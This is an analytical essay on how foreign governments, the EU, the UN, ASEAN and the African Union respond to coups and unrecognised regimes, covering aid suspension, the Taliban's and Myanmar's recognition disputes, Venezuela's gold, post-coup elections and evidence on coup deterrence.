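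The remaining military aid has also become less predictable. Lee (2026), in *US strips millions in military aid from Europe and Mideast*, reports that in September 2026 the State Department moved $52 million from Slovakia, North Macedonia, Tunisia and Iraq to Panama, Peru, Ecuador and Colombia, to support conservative-leaning governments. None of these cuts was a response to a coup. If a government can lose aid for political reasons while obeying its constitution, the threat of losing it after a coup deters officers less.

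The administration may also be applying the clause less readily. In July 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations listed coup restrictions on Niger, Burkina Faso, Myanmar, Mali and Sudan. The list did not include Madagascar or Guinea-Bissau, where soldiers had seized power in late 2025. The State Department may have doubted that the ousted presidents were duly elected, or it may have made no decision.

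### The European Union's alternative

The European Union has long had a broader and more flexible power to suspend aid. In 2000 it signed the Cotonou Agreement with nearly 80 African, Caribbean and Pacific states, which made human rights, democratic principles and the rule of law "essential elements" of the partnership. If a government violated them, Article 96 allowed the EU to call consultations and then take "appropriate measures", with suspension as a last resort, though in urgent cases it could take measures without consulting first.

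This power also covered incumbents who broke the rules to stay in office. In 2009 the EU froze budget support to Niger after Tandja extended his mandate, while Section 7008 could not apply because nobody had yet deposed him. The EU could also release money in stages. After Fiji's coup of December 2006, it tied aid for the sugar industry to progress towards an election, and cancelled the 2009 payment when the government failed to hold one.

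The Samoa Agreement, which replaced Cotonou and has applied provisionally since January 2024, keeps the essential elements and a similar procedure. The EU can stop payments without first deciding whether an event meets the definition of a coup. In 2023 it suspended budget support and security cooperation with Niger within days. But European governments have discretion as well. After Chad's military council took power in April 2021, the EU did not suspend its aid, and its foreign policy chief attended Idriss Déby's funeral.

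## Recognition disputes over the Taliban and Myanmar's junta

Under Section 7008, one government decides whether to stop its own aid, but recognition involves foreign ministries, the United Nations, courts and banks, which each decide whom to treat as a country's government and often disagree. The Taliban in Afghanistan and the generals in Myanmar both took power in 2021, and both have won acceptance from some of these bodies but not others. The Taliban's takeover was not a coup, because they were insurgents fighting the state from outside, but it is the clearest recent test of what happens when almost every government refuses to recognise a new regime.

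### Who decides

A state formally recognises a government by declaring that it does or by acting in a way that can have no other meaning. Working contact covers everything short of that, such as talks, trade, consular business and visas. The two are hard to tell apart because many states have moved towards Estrada's approach and no longer announce recognition of governments.

Two Myanmar ambassadors broke with the junta in early 2021, and whether they kept their posts depended largely on whether the British government or the UN made the decision. In London, the military attaché locked Kyaw Zwar Minn out of the embassy one evening in April. The British government condemned the junta's behaviour but accepted its notice that he no longer held the post. The junta also dismissed Kyaw Moe Tun, the ambassador to the UN in New York, but he still represents Myanmar there.

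The UN sends rival claims to its Credentials Committee. Each delegation needs a letter from its head of state, head of government or foreign minister. If two letters arrive for one country, under a 1950 resolution UN bodies should consider the purposes of the UN Charter and the circumstances of the case, which leaves them almost free to choose. The committee normally works by consensus, and the United States, China and Russia sit on it every year, so it tends to postpone the hardest cases. Postponement keeps the existing delegation in place, which favours whichever side the ambassador supports. If Myanmar's ambassador, Kyaw Moe Tun, had backed the generals, postponement would have protected their seat.

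In February 2022 the UN's International Court of Justice let the junta's appointees speak for Myanmar in a genocide case brought by The Gambia, although the General Assembly seated different representatives. The court's president explained that the parties were states, not particular governments. On 19 November 2026 the court found that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, according to Burma Campaign UK's *UNGA Keeps Ambassador Kyaw Moe Tun* (2026).

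A bank may have to pay again if it pays out a country's money on the wrong person's instructions, so it usually freezes the account and waits for a court or a finance ministry to tell it what to do.

### Venezuela's gold in London

The Bank of England faced this problem over about 31 tonnes of gold it held for Venezuela's central bank. In January 2019 Juan Guaidó, the head of the opposition-led parliament, declared himself interim president in place of Nicolás Maduro. Each man appointed a board to run the central bank, and the boards gave conflicting instructions about the gold.

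When ministers have not said whom they recognise, English judges look largely at the facts. In a 1992 case about the proceeds of a cargo of rice bought for Somalia, the judge considered whether the claimants were the constitutional government, how much of the country they administered and how other states dealt with them. The claimants, a self-proclaimed interim government, controlled little territory, and he ruled against them. In Venezuela, Maduro controlled the army and the ministries, so he would have had a good case on that test. But in February 2019 Britain departed from its usual practice and announced that it recognised Guaidó. In December 2021 the Supreme Court held that judges must treat such a statement as conclusive, so they could not accept Guaidó as president in law and Maduro as president in fact. The following July the High Court refused to give effect to Venezuelan judgments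 annulling the appointment of Guaidó's board, and ruled in the board's favour.

Guaidó never governed Venezuela, and his allies dissolved his interim government at the end of 2022. An American military raid removed Maduro in January 2026, and his deputy, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president, but the gold stayed at the Bank of England. Bachner (2026), in *Venezuelas letzte große Reserve*, reported in August that Caracas wanted to use it to pay for rebuilding after an earthquake. In October Rodríguez publicly demanded its return and called the Bank's refusal theft, according to Jamaica Observer's *Venezuelan leader demands Bank of England return gold* (2026). Perfil's *Venezuela exigió al Banco de Inglaterra la devolución inmediata de sus reservas* (2026) noted that the British ruling in the opposition's favour still stood. Martinez (2026), in *Venezuela Gold Doubles in Value in London*,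 calculated that the gold was by then worth about $4 billion, twice the value a British court had given it in 2022.

Maduro was an incumbent rather than a coup leader, but the legal reasoning would also apply to a junta. A short foreign ministry statement was enough to block his access to billions of dollars, but it did almost nothing to put his rival in power.

### Afghanistan's reserves and its UN seat

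When the Taliban entered Kabul on 15 August 2021, Afghanistan's central bank had more than $9 billion abroad, about $7 billion of it at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The United States blocked access within days. The International Monetary Fund withheld over $400 million in reserve assets that Afghanistan was about to receive, because it was unclear which government other states would recognise. The World Bank stopped paying the Afghan government, which had relied on foreign grants for about three quarters of public spending. Afghan banks ran short of cash and limited withdrawals, and the economy shrank by roughly a quarter in two years.

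In February 2022 President Joe Biden divided the Afghan central bank's money in New York in half. That September the United States and Switzerland set up the Afghan Fund, a foundation in Geneva, and the United States moved $3.5 billion into it. Two Afghan economists, a Swiss official and an American official run the fund. The US government said it would not support returning the money until the central bank could show that it was free of political interference and had proper controls against money laundering. In the fund's first three years the trustees sent nothing to the central bank, and interest raised the balance to about $4 billion.

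The other half of the central bank's reserves stayed in New York, where families of victims of the September 2001 attacks, who held unpaid court judgments against the Taliban, tried to seize it. In February 2023 a federal judge, George Daniels, refused to give them the money. He reasoned that the central bank's assets could count as the Taliban's only if the Taliban were Afghanistan's government, and that under the American constitution only the president can decide that. An appeals court upheld the outcome in 2025, ruling that the central bank had immunity. Non-recognition kept the reserves from the Taliban and also helped keep them from the Taliban's creditors.

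The Taliban also failed to get the UN seat. They nominated a spokesman, Suhail Shaheen, in September 2021, but the Credentials Committee deferred a decision that December and again in later years. The ambassador of the fallen republic resigned within weeks of the first deferral and left the mission to a more junior diplomat, Naseer Ahmad Faiq. The government that had sent Faiq no longer existed, even in exile. Similarly, during the first Taliban regime, from 1996 to 2001, the government they had driven out of Kabul kept the seat.

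### Ambassadors without recognition

Russia took the Taliban off its list of terrorist organisations in April 2025 and recognised their government in July. No other state had followed by early November 2026, as Prokerala's *Taliban admin yet to gain global recognition, except from Russia* (2026) reported. But several have come close by exchanging ambassadors.

| Country | Accepted a Taliban ambassador | Its own ambassador presented credentials in Kabul |
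|---|---|---|
| China | January 2024 | September 2023 |
| United Arab Emirates | August 2024 | November 2025 |
| Uzbekistan | October 2024 | November 2024 |
| Russia | January 2026, after recognition | Embassy never closed |
| Qatar | No | December 2025 |
| Belarus | No | November 2026, non-resident |

Lawyers have traditionally treated a formal exchange of ambassadors as implied recognition. China maintains that it has not recognised the Taliban, although President Xi Jinping received their ambassador's credentials in person. Belarus's ambassador, the newest to arrive in Afghanistan, took the more tentative step of giving the foreign minister a copy of his letter of credence, according to Afghanistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Non-Resident Ambassador of Belarus to Afghanistan*. An ambassador who lives elsewhere lets a government deal with Kabul without reopening an embassy there.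 Norway and Nicaragua have also appointed non-resident ambassadors, and the United States and Spain run their Afghan embassies from Doha, according to Prokerala's *Diplomatic outreach to Taliban grows, but global recognition remains elusive* (2026).

European governments have made contact with the Taliban mostly because of migration. Germany wants to deport Afghans and needs the Taliban to identify them and issue papers. In November 2026 it reportedly granted visas to four more diplomats chosen by the Taliban, while insisting that such technical cooperation was not recognition (Ariana News' *Germany reportedly approves visas for four new Afghan diplomats* (2026)). India has also expanded trade and kept a mission in Kabul without recognising the Taliban government.

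Working contact has given the Taliban much of what they need to govern. They collect customs duties, trade with all their neighbours and sell coal and other minerals. In January 2023, two and a half years before any state recognised them, they signed an oil contract with a Chinese company. They had something close to Pogge's resource privilege, at least with buyers nearby, but hardly any of the borrowing privilege. They still had no access to the reserves, World Bank loans or the UN seat, and many of their leaders were under UN sanctions.

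The Taliban made few concessions for these gains. An Afghan lecturer quoted by Prokerala said that foreign states' conditions for recognition centred on an inclusive government, human rights and the promises the Taliban had made to the United States at Doha in 2020. The Taliban have kept girls out of secondary school since 2021, and in December 2022 they barred women from universities. Hürriyet Daily News' *Five years on, Taliban broadens diplomatic ties* identifies the treatment of women and girls as the main obstacle to recognition, but governments have dealt with the Taliban anyway because of trade, security and migration.

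### Myanmar's generals and their critic at the UN

Myanmar's army arrested the elected leader, Aung San Suu Kyi, on 1 February 2021, and its commander, Min Aung Hlaing, took power. Ousted legislators and their allies formed a rival National Unity Government (NUG) that April. It has no capital, but unlike the fallen Afghan republic, it can cite an election victory in November 2020 and has allied armed forces inside the country.

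Within days of the coup, the generals tried to withdraw about $1 billion of Myanmar's reserves from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Officials there stalled the transfer until Biden signed an order blocking it. Losing access to this money hurt much less than the freeze on Afghanistan's reserves, because Myanmar kept most of its reserves elsewhere. The junta also inherited about $350 million in emergency money that the IMF had paid out shortly before the coup and could not get back. The United States, the EU and Britain sanctioned senior officers and the army's two large business groups, and the EU and the United States later targeted the state oil and gas company. Myanmar continued to sell gas to Thailand and China.

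In May 2021 the junta nominated a former colonel, Aung Thurein, to replace Kyaw Moe Tun as Myanmar's UN ambassador. The UN Credentials Committee has postponed the matter ever since. The government in Naypyidaw pressed harder in 2026 and said in September that Kyaw Moe Tun was occupying the post illegitimately, according to Frontier Myanmar's *Myanmar regime says UN envoy illegitimate ahead of credentials decision* (2026). On 2 December the committee deferred its decision again. Its nine members were China and Russia, which both support the generals, and the United States, the Bahamas, Belgium, Benin, Jamaica, Uganda and Vanuatu, according to DVB's *Ambassador Kyaw Moe Tun retains Myanmar’s seat at the United Nations* (2026).

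The committee did not reject Aung Thurein or endorse the NUG, and it can reopen the question next year. A statement by 191 civil society groups, published by Burma Campaign UK, therefore reads too much into the decision when it calls it principled and proof that the UN would not legitimise the junta. Still, Kyaw Moe Tun can go on accusing the army of war crimes from Myanmar's seat, and the generals clearly mind, since they have been trying to remove him for more than five years.

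### ASEAN and the elections

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), whose 11 members include Myanmar, works by consensus and has no clause for suspending a government after a coup. In April 2021 its leaders agreed with junta leader Min Aung Hlaing on a five-point plan that called for an end to violence, dialogue among all sides, an ASEAN mediator and humanitarian aid. He did not carry it out. That October ASEAN barred him from its summit and said Myanmar could send only a "non-political" representative. It has since applied the same rule to summits and foreign ministers' meetings.

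This was severe by ASEAN's standards, but Plunkett and Tansey, in *Contesting the Anti-Coup Norm*, doubt that it reflected much belief in the norm. They class ASEAN as a "norm waverer" that both promoters and resisters of the norm try to win over. They argue that ASEAN made commitments under outside pressure, mainly because its members worried about the organisation's reputation and credibility. If they are right, the commitments would probably weaken once the pressure eased.

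The generals then tried to solve the problem with an election, held in three rounds on 28 December 2025 and 11 and 25 January 2026. Suu Kyi remained in detention. The authorities had dissolved her party in 2023 and had made criticism of the vote a crime. They held no voting in about a fifth of the country's townships, mostly because of the war. The army's Union Solidarity and Development Party won easily, adding to the quarter of parliamentary seats that the constitution reserves for officers. The new parliament elected Min Aung Hlaing president.

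Russia, China, Belarus and India sent observers to Myanmar's election, while Western governments and UN human rights officials dismissed it. ASEAN did not endorse the vote, but Thailand and several other members increased their dealings with the new government during 2026, and American officials held secret talks with it, according to a Reuters report in CP24, *ASEAN keeps Myanmar restrictions but opens path to political return* (2026). The election probably gave these governments a convenient reason for a shift they already wanted to make, since it changed Min Aung Hlaing's title much more than it changed who held power.

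ASEAN's leaders had been due to decide on Myanmar's return when they met in Manila on 15 November 2026. *ASEAN to defer decision on Myanmar’s return at upcoming summit* (The Straits Times, 2026) suggested that Suu Kyi's continued detention may have held them back. They kept the exclusion in place but agreed that they might gradually restore full representation if Myanmar made "sustained and concrete" progress on the five points. *ASEAN sets conditions for Myanmar’s return to summit* (Millenas, 2026) quotes the Philippine foreign secretary, Theresa Lazaro, as saying that ASEAN would set out what it expected and monitor the results. The leaders also encouraged members to engage with Myanmar individually.

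### Engagement or holding out

In these cases non-recognition worked best where one institution abroad controlled something the new rulers wanted. The Federal Reserve could hold the Afghan reserves, the Bank of England could hold Venezuela's gold, and the UN Credentials Committee could leave an ambassador in place, all by doing nothing. Non-recognition did not remove any of these rulers. The Taliban have governed for more than five years, Min Aung Hlaing has become president, and it was American soldiers who removed Maduro. It also did little to change how they ruled. Burma Campaign UK itself accepts that the UN seat does not protect civilians from airstrikes, and DVB counted at least 100 people killed by airstrikes in the two weeks after the genocide ruling.

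People who favour engagement argue that if five years without recognition have not reopened girls' schools in Afghanistan, a sixth is unlikely to, and that ordinary Afghans meanwhile suffer from the broken banking system. Neighbouring countries cannot easily wait either. Thailand shares a border of some 2,400 kilometres with Myanmar, where the war has killed 100,000 people and displaced more than 3.5 million, according to UN estimates cited by CP24. Aid agencies need permits from whoever controls the roads. These are good reasons for working contact but weaker ones for recognition, because Germany and India got most of what they wanted from Kabul without granting it.

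The case for withholding Myanmar's seat at ASEAN summits is mostly about timing. Lin (2026), in *ASEAN must hold the line on Five-Point Consensus for Myanmar’s reintegration*, argues that Myanmar's return should follow progress that ASEAN can see, rather than be offered in the hope of progress later. A government that has its seat back has less reason to release prisoners or stop bombing villages, and ASEAN would need a new consensus to take the seat away again. Withholding the seat also keeps a platform for the people the army overthrew. It may also deter other officers in the region from staging coups, though nobody has shown how much weight they give to a seat at a summit.

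Russia's recognition of the Taliban gives Lin's argument some support. Moscow granted the recognition the Taliban had sought for four years, and their rules on women stayed the same. But the Taliban had also refused to change those rules while Moscow was withholding recognition, so the case fits equally well with the view that outsiders could offer nothing the leadership wanted enough to change them.

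The two countries probably call for different policies. In Afghanistan no rival government is waiting to return, so refusing contact with the Taliban mainly means having no contact with Afghanistan. In Myanmar the generals have an elected rival and do not control the whole country, so accepting them would amount to taking a side in a war they have not won. ASEAN's compromise is weak on this point because it encourages Min Aung Hlaing's neighbours to visit him while he waits for a seat at the summit. His government needs trade, gas buyers and quiet borders, so the visits may be worth more to it than the seat.

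## Elections held by coup leaders

Since the early 1990s, donors and regional bodies have demanded elections from coup leaders and promised aid, loans and readmission in return. Myanmar's generals were offering other governments this exchange when they held their election. In Niger in 1999, foreign aid paid for about 80 per cent of the government's operating budget. Major Daouda Malam Wanké, who had just seized power, assured the European Union that elections would come soon and asked it for money. General Salou Djibo, who led Niger's 2010 coup, also organised an election. Goemans (2014) notes in *A coup for democracy?* that Djibo did so only after securing immunity for himself and his fellow plotters. He did not stand, and an elected civilian took over in 2011.

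Coup leaders also have domestic reasons to hold elections. *Clouds with silver linings* (Dahl and Gleditsch, 2023) reports that fewer than half of them stay in power for two years. It also cites a finding that more than a third of leaders who lose power irregularly are in prison or dead within a year, compared with 2 per cent of those who leave office regularly. An election can give a coup leader either a stronger claim to stay or a safer way to leave, so a vote after a coup does not by itself prove that foreign pressure worked.

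### Marinov and Goemans on aid and elections

The best-known evidence that it did work comes from Goemans and Marinov (2008), in *Putsch for Democracy*, a draft revised over several years. From a database of political leaders, they identified 233 successful coups between 1960 and 2004, including some rebel takeovers that Powell and Thyne would leave out. They then measured how long each country took to hold a competitive election, meaning one with opposition candidates, several parties and the real ruler's office at stake. This gave them 202 usable cases in 139 countries.

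Twenty per cent of coups between 1960 and 1990 led to a competitive election within five years, compared with 68 per cent of coups after 1990. Goemans and Marinov (2011), in *Electoral Reversals*, used new election data and put the two figures at 25 and 74 per cent. The Monkey Cage's *coups and democracy* (2012) reported about two thirds for the later period, based on another draft. The share depends on the coding, but every version shows the increase. The final article, *Coups and Democracy* (Marinov and Goemans 2013, in print 2014), kept the main claims that most successful coups before 1991 installed durable rulers, that most later ones led to competitive elections, and that the countries most dependent on Western aid held them first.

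To test the role of aid, they estimated the chance of an election in each year after a coup. Before 1991, a country's dependence on aid made no detectable difference. Between 1991 and 2001, according to the 2011 draft, the yearly chance was 12 per cent in the least dependent countries and 30 per cent in the most dependent. However, on the draft's own averages, the 12 per cent figure corresponds to a negative level of aid, and the chance at zero aid would be roughly 17 per cent. Western aid fell by 20 per cent after coups in the later period, but had not fallen after coups before 1991. Countries that held elections were more likely to get the aid back.

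This is good evidence that donors mattered, though aid explains only part of the change. Former French colonies and countries with fast-growing economies also held elections sooner after 1991, and Goemans and Marinov admit they cannot explain the result for growth. They stopped this analysis at 2001 because the September 11 attacks might have changed what donors cared about and because China was becoming an alternative source of money.

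Their theory treats the coup and the election as linked decisions. Let keeping power be worth 1 to the plotters, and let β be their chance of keeping it without a vote. An election is worth *m* to them, because it moves policy towards what the average voter wants, and leaving the present government alone is worth *s*. If the coup succeeds with probability α, plotters act when

α × (the larger of β and *m*) > *s*

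and afterwards they hold an election if *m* is larger than β. Suppose, with invented numbers, that α = 0.5, β = 0.8, *m* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.3. The coup is worth 0.4, so they seize power and keep it. If the threat of losing aid cuts β to 0.4, they would have to hold an election, the coup is worth only 0.25, and they stay in barracks. Officers who dislike the government more, with *s* at 0.2, still act and then call a vote. Donor pressure should therefore produce fewer coups, and more elections after the coups that still happen. Goemans and Marinov found much better evidence for the second effect. The number of coups did fall after the Cold War, but in their 2011 draft aid-dependent countries were no less likely than others to have one.

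### What the elections changed

Tansey objects that an election is a poor measure of democracy, because rulers can rig it and use it to entrench themselves. In *Contrary to recent reports, coups are not a catalyst for democracy* (Oxford University Press, 2016), he uses the Polity index, which rates countries on a 21-point scale from full autocracy to full democracy. Across all countries that had coups after 1991, the average score rose by less than one point in five years.

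Goemans and Marinov had anticipated part of this objection. In their 2008 draft, the coup leader was out of power after 65 per cent of the post-Cold War elections, and in the 2011 draft after 76 per cent. Observers judged about four in five of the elections they monitored to be broadly free. Polity scores rose by about two points around these elections. Tansey's average is lower, but it includes countries that held no election. The two sets of figures are compatible, since many of the elections moved the coup leader out of office but few of the countries became stable democracies.

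Dahl and Gleditsch found that an average close to zero can also hide large movements in opposite directions. They tracked yearly changes in Polity scores worldwide from 1950 to 2019 and included failed coups. In the year of a coup and the two years after it, the score changed in 25 per cent of cases, compared with 6 per cent at other times. It was about as likely to fall as to rise.

Popular mobilisation, which they define as a large non-violent campaign for a change of regime, helps to explain the direction. In countries that were not already democracies, they find that a successful coup without such a campaign is associated with a fall of about one point that year. When a coup and a campaign coincided, they estimate a rise of about 1.7 points, compared with 1.1 for a campaign alone. They argue that a divided elite facing mass protest has more reason to offer reforms, as in Portugal after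 1974. But when they add democracies to the sample, the predicted gain from a successful coup with a campaign almost disappears, so protest seems to help mainly when officers overthrow a dictatorship. Egypt's 2013 coup came amid enormous protests and led to a harsher autocracy.

One result for Africa is more hopeful. *An Assessment Of The 'Democratic' Coup Theory* (2014), which covers 1952 to 2012, estimates that by the end of that period a country with a recent coup was four times as likely to begin a democratic transition as one without. However, Dahl and Gleditsch cite a finding that half of the democratic transitions that follow coups fail within ten years.

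### Four coup leaders on the ballot

In the African elections that matter most for the current argument, the man who had taken power stood himself.

| Country | Takeover | Presidential election | His official share | Rivals who could not stand | African Union's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | July 2013 | May 2014 | 97% | The Muslim Brotherhood, which the government had banned | Ended suspension in June 2014 |
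| Chad | April 2021 | 6 May 2024 | 61% | Ten would-be candidates whom the Constitutional Council rejected | Had never suspended Chad; congratulated it |
| Gabon | August 2023 | 12 April 2025 | 95% | Ali Bongo, under a new rule against foreign spouses | Ended suspension on 30 April 2025 |
| Guinea | September 2021 | 28 December 2025 | 87% | Alpha Condé and Cellou Dalein Diallo, under new age and residence rules | Ended suspension on 22 January 2026 |

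All four candidacies conflicted with the African Union's (AU) ban on coup leaders standing in the elections that end a transition. The ban covers even states that had not ratified the Charter, such as Egypt. The AU still readmitted Egypt about three weeks after the vote. El-Sisi had little need to please Western donors, because Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states had offered his government $12 billion soon after the coup.

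In Chad, where the AU's Peace and Security Council had ruled Mahamat Déby ineligible, soldiers killed Yaya Dillo, a prominent opponent, about two months before the election. *Can AU's anti-coup norm survive* (Dersso, 2025) describes how the AU split over the result. The head of its Commission did not congratulate Chad, and later explained that congratulations would have violated the Council's decisions. The Council itself congratulated Chad, listed it among the countries that had "successfully" held elections and invited it to address a meeting.

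The Council did not even object before Gabon's election. It sent a mission there beforehand, and local civil society groups warned the mission that the vote would entrench General Brice Oligui Nguema. Dersso found no sign that the mission raised the ban with him. Dersso and Shewadeg put Oligui Nguema's vote share at about 90 per cent, the provisional result, while allAfrica's *Elections, Coups and Crackdowns* puts it at close to 95 per cent, in line with the final count.

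Guinea's junta had set itself stricter limits, since its own transitional charter barred its members from standing. A new constitution, approved by referendum in September 2025, removed that bar and lengthened the presidential term. *Cementing Junta Rule*, an analysis by the American think tank CSIS, traces the method to Chad: a national dialogue, a referendum that lets junta leaders run, and then an election whose winner is in little doubt. Asiedu's *Guinea, Gabon, and the judicial certification of post-coup rule in Africa* adds that courts in Guinea and Gabon certified the results, which gave the new presidents a constitutional title to office. General Mamadi Doumbouya took office on 17 January 2026. Five days later the Council congratulated him and, as Saeed and Weldemariam point out, treated the election as a return to constitutional order.

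### The juntas that postponed

Coup leaders in Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger have prolonged their rule without holding elections. Burkina Faso's junta extended its transition by five years in May 2024. In Niger, General Tiani was sworn in for a five-year term in March 2025, and that July Mali's appointed legislature gave Goïta a five-year term that can be renewed without an election.

This is nearly the opposite of what Marinov and Goemans found for the 1990s. Gabon, an oil exporter that received little aid, held its vote within 20 months, while three of the world's poorest and most aid-dependent states held none. A few cases cannot overturn their result, but Goemans's explanation suggests why the pattern might have changed. He argued that coup leaders gave in to Western donors because the Soviet collapse had left them with nobody else to ask for aid.

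In January 2026 the leader of Guinea-Bissau's junta, General Horta Inta-a, set elections for 6 December and ruled himself out as a candidate. allAfrica's *Les angles morts de la transition?* (2026), an analysis by Mamadou Ndao, described the date as an apparent gesture to ECOWAS and reported doubts that the junta would keep it. Voters approved a new constitution in a referendum on 30 August, with 70 per cent in favour. On 26 November, the first anniversary of the coup, Inta-a postponed the elections by two years, blaming a lack of technical, material and financial means, according to allAfrica's *Guinea-Bissau Junta Delays Presidential Vote for 2 Years* (2026). Four days later the transitional council changed its charter to allow him and his prime minister to stand, allAfrica's *Les chefs de la transition éligibles à la présidentielle* (2026) reported.

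### Accept the vote or refuse it

Once a coup leader decides to run for president, other governments have no good choice. If they accept his victory, he keeps the presidency and regains whatever they had withheld, and officers elsewhere learn that they can hold an election without losing power. In the arithmetic above, an election he is sure to win might be worth 0.9 to him instead of 0.5. That would raise the value of the coup from 0.25 to 0.45, and the officers whom donor pressure had deterred would then attempt one.

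If other governments announce that they will reject the result of an election, a coup leader loses one of his main reasons for holding it and may rule by decree instead, as Goïta does. Even a lopsided election can restore a parliament, fix the length of a term and give the opposition a date to organise around. But much less is lost by not holding one when the coup leader would run without his main rivals on the ballot. Refusing to recognise the result therefore does the least harm in the cases covered by the African ban on coup leaders standing for election, which is a fairly strong argument for enforcing the ban.

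Dersso thinks African governments have stopped enforcing the ban on coup leaders standing for election mainly because having so many members suspended for so long makes it hard to cooperate on other problems. He rejects the idea that this practice is creating a new customary rule that lets coup leaders stand, because governments would hardly mean to adopt a rule that endangers them. In April 2025 he called the trend an aberration of the period, but Guinea's readmission nine months later makes that harder to maintain. He and Shewadeg now want the AU to reaffirm the ban publicly even where it cannot enforce it. This would preserve the legal rule, but it would probably not deter an officer who has watched Oligui Nguema and Doumbouya win elections and bring their countries back into the AU.

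Djibo's bargain in Niger looks more promising. He gave up the presidency in return for immunity, which left the coup unpunished but made it worth much less to him. Foreign governments have the best chance of getting such terms early, while the junta still needs money and has not yet written a constitution that suits it. They would also have to set a penalty for breaking the terms. Within two months of taking power, Inta-a promised not to stand for election, but ten months later his own council released him from the promise.

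## Whether international pressure deters coups

If the threat of isolation deters officers, coups should have become rarer once other states began to punish them, and rarest where punishment was most likely. Researchers have tested this mainly with the list of coup attempts that Powell and Thyne published in 2011 and still update. In Africa, attempts fell by more than half between the 1990s and the 2010s, then rose again after 2020. The extent to which foreign pressure contributed to either change is much harder to establish.

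### Coup attempts since 1950

Powell and Thyne's original list has 457 coup attempts in 94 countries between 1950 and 2010. Attempts were most frequent in the mid-1960s, with smaller peaks in the mid-1970s and early 1990s. In Democracy Paradox's *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion*, a late 2022 interview, Singh puts the Cold War average at around ten attempts a year. Voice of America's *By The Numbers*, which uses an updated version of the list, gives a total of 492 by October 2023, which implies an average of fewer than three attempts a year after 2010.

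Most of those later attempts took place in Africa. The table gives Voice of America's figures for the continent by decade. The last row adds the coups in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau and the failed attempt in Benin, consistent with the later totals in *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups* (Yekple and Mitkov, 2026).

| Period | Attempts in Africa | Successes | Attempts per year | Successes per year | Success rate |
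|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–59 | 6 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 50% |
| 1960–69 | 41 | 25 | 4.1 | 2.5 | 61% |
| 1970–79 | 42 | 18 | 4.2 | 1.8 | 43% |
| 1980–89 | 39 | 22 | 3.9 | 2.2 | 56% |
| 1990–99 | 39 | 16 | 3.9 | 1.6 | 41% |
| 2000–09 | 22 | 8 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 36% |
| 2010–19 | 17 | 8 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 47% |
| 2020–25 | 17 | 11 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 65% |

African officers attempted as many coups in the 1990s as in the 1980s, so the end of the Cold War did not immediately make coups rarer in Africa. Attempts became rarer only after 2000, the year of the Lomé Declaration. Since 2020, attempts have been less frequent than in the 1990s, but successful coups have been slightly more frequent.

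Powell and Thyne's list provisionally includes the mutiny against General Tiani in Niger on 29 August 2026, which allAfrica's *Le coup d'État manqué au pays rappelle aux dirigeants militaires leurs promesses* (2026) calls the biggest challenge to his rule so far. They warn that they will soon revise the list substantially, so all these counts may change.

### How much of the decline the African Union can claim

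Powell, Lasley and Schiel (2016), in *Combating Coups D'État In Africa, 1950–2014*, examined whether the threat of African Union sanctions deters plotters. They found a meaningful decline in coup activity under the AU, larger than the decline after the Cold War. Their analysis also takes account of how many democracies surround a country. In a 2021 article for ACCORD, a South African conflict-resolution organisation, Powell, Reynolds and Chacha reported that coup attempts under the AU fell by nearly 60 per cent from earlier levels, and by nearly 50 per cent from the years between the end of the Cold War and the AU's founding.

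In their 2016 article, Powell and colleagues also found that the decline in coups was no weaker in states where they expected the AU to have little leverage. This is harder to reconcile with deterrence, because officers who were weighing up penalties should have been less deterred where the AU could do less harm. The AU's condemnation may have worked in another way, such as by signalling to donors that they should act too. Or something unrelated to the AU may have reduced coups in both groups of states. Africa Center's *Combating Coups d'Etat in Africa, 1950–2014*, a short summary of the article, credits the decline partly to regional organisations' "leveraging power", which is more than this result supports.

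Souaré (2014), in *The African Union as a norm entrepreneur on military coups d'état*, makes a simpler comparison of coup rates over time. He counts 88 successful military coups in Africa from 1952 to 2012, of which 63 took place before 1990, 15 between 1990 and the Lomé Declaration, and 10 after it. The rate fell from about 1.7 a year before 1990 to 1.4 in the 1990s and 0.8 after Lomé. Souaré attributes the decline to the AU's policy, with help from regional bodies, foreign partners and "other factors", but comparing rates over time cannot separate their effects.

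According to Powell, Reynolds and Chacha, Souaré found that the African Union suspended the new government after every coup between 2004 and 2012, and that half of these juntas had to give up power. An officer planning a coup in 2012 therefore had good reason to expect punishment.

Wobig's *Defending democracy with international law* (2015), cited by Powell and colleagues, argues that democracy clauses in treaties prevent coup attempts. These clauses allow a better test than comparing a whole continent before and after a single date, because researchers can compare states that have accepted them with states that have not, in the same year. But governments choose whether to sign. If those with loyal armies are more likely to sign, signatories will have fewer coup attempts even if the clauses have no effect.

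### Other explanations for the decline

The anti-coup norm spread while much else was changing. Singh notes that some researchers attribute the fall in coups to the superpowers no longer encouraging them, while others attribute it to smaller rewards and larger penalties. African countries also held more elections, and many became richer. Powell told Voice of America that coups have become increasingly confined to the world's poorest countries, which suggests that wealth matters a good deal.

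A fall in coups can also sustain itself. Singh describes a "coup trap", in which one coup makes the next more likely because soldiers who have seen a takeover succeed expect others to back the next one. By the same logic, if foreign pressure, economic growth or luck gave a country ten years without a coup, its officers should become less confident that one could work, and attempts might stay rare after the original cause had gone. The figures for 2015 might therefore still reflect foreign pressure in 2002, or anything else that happened that year.

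Comparing regions doesn't settle whether international pressure deters coups. Coups have almost disappeared in Latin America, even though the OAS has weaker rules than the AU. Powell and Thyne's list has 145 attempts there by 2010 and only one more by October 2023. Africa has the strictest rules and most of the recent attempts, but African governments adopted those rules in response to frequent coups, so the comparison doesn't show that strict rules are ineffective.

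The plots that officers abandoned would be the best evidence of deterrence, but few of them leave a record. The political scientist Patrick McGowan counted 80 successful coups, 108 failed attempts and 139 plots in sub-Saharan Africa between 1956 and 2001, according to the Wilson Quarterly. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a worldwide dataset that starts in 1945, includes 281 conspiracies among its 1,161 events. The plots in both counts are mostly ones that a government uncovered or said it had uncovered, not ones that officers dropped.

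Success rates provide indirect and mixed evidence of deterrence. In the simple model of a plotter's decision, a larger expected penalty deters the riskiest plots, so the remaining attempts should succeed more often. As the model predicts, the worldwide success rate was higher from 2003 to 2010, when 12 of 18 attempts succeeded, than over the whole period since 1950, when about half did. In Africa, however, the success rate fell to 36 per cent in the decade after Lomé, the lowest in the table. Both samples are small.

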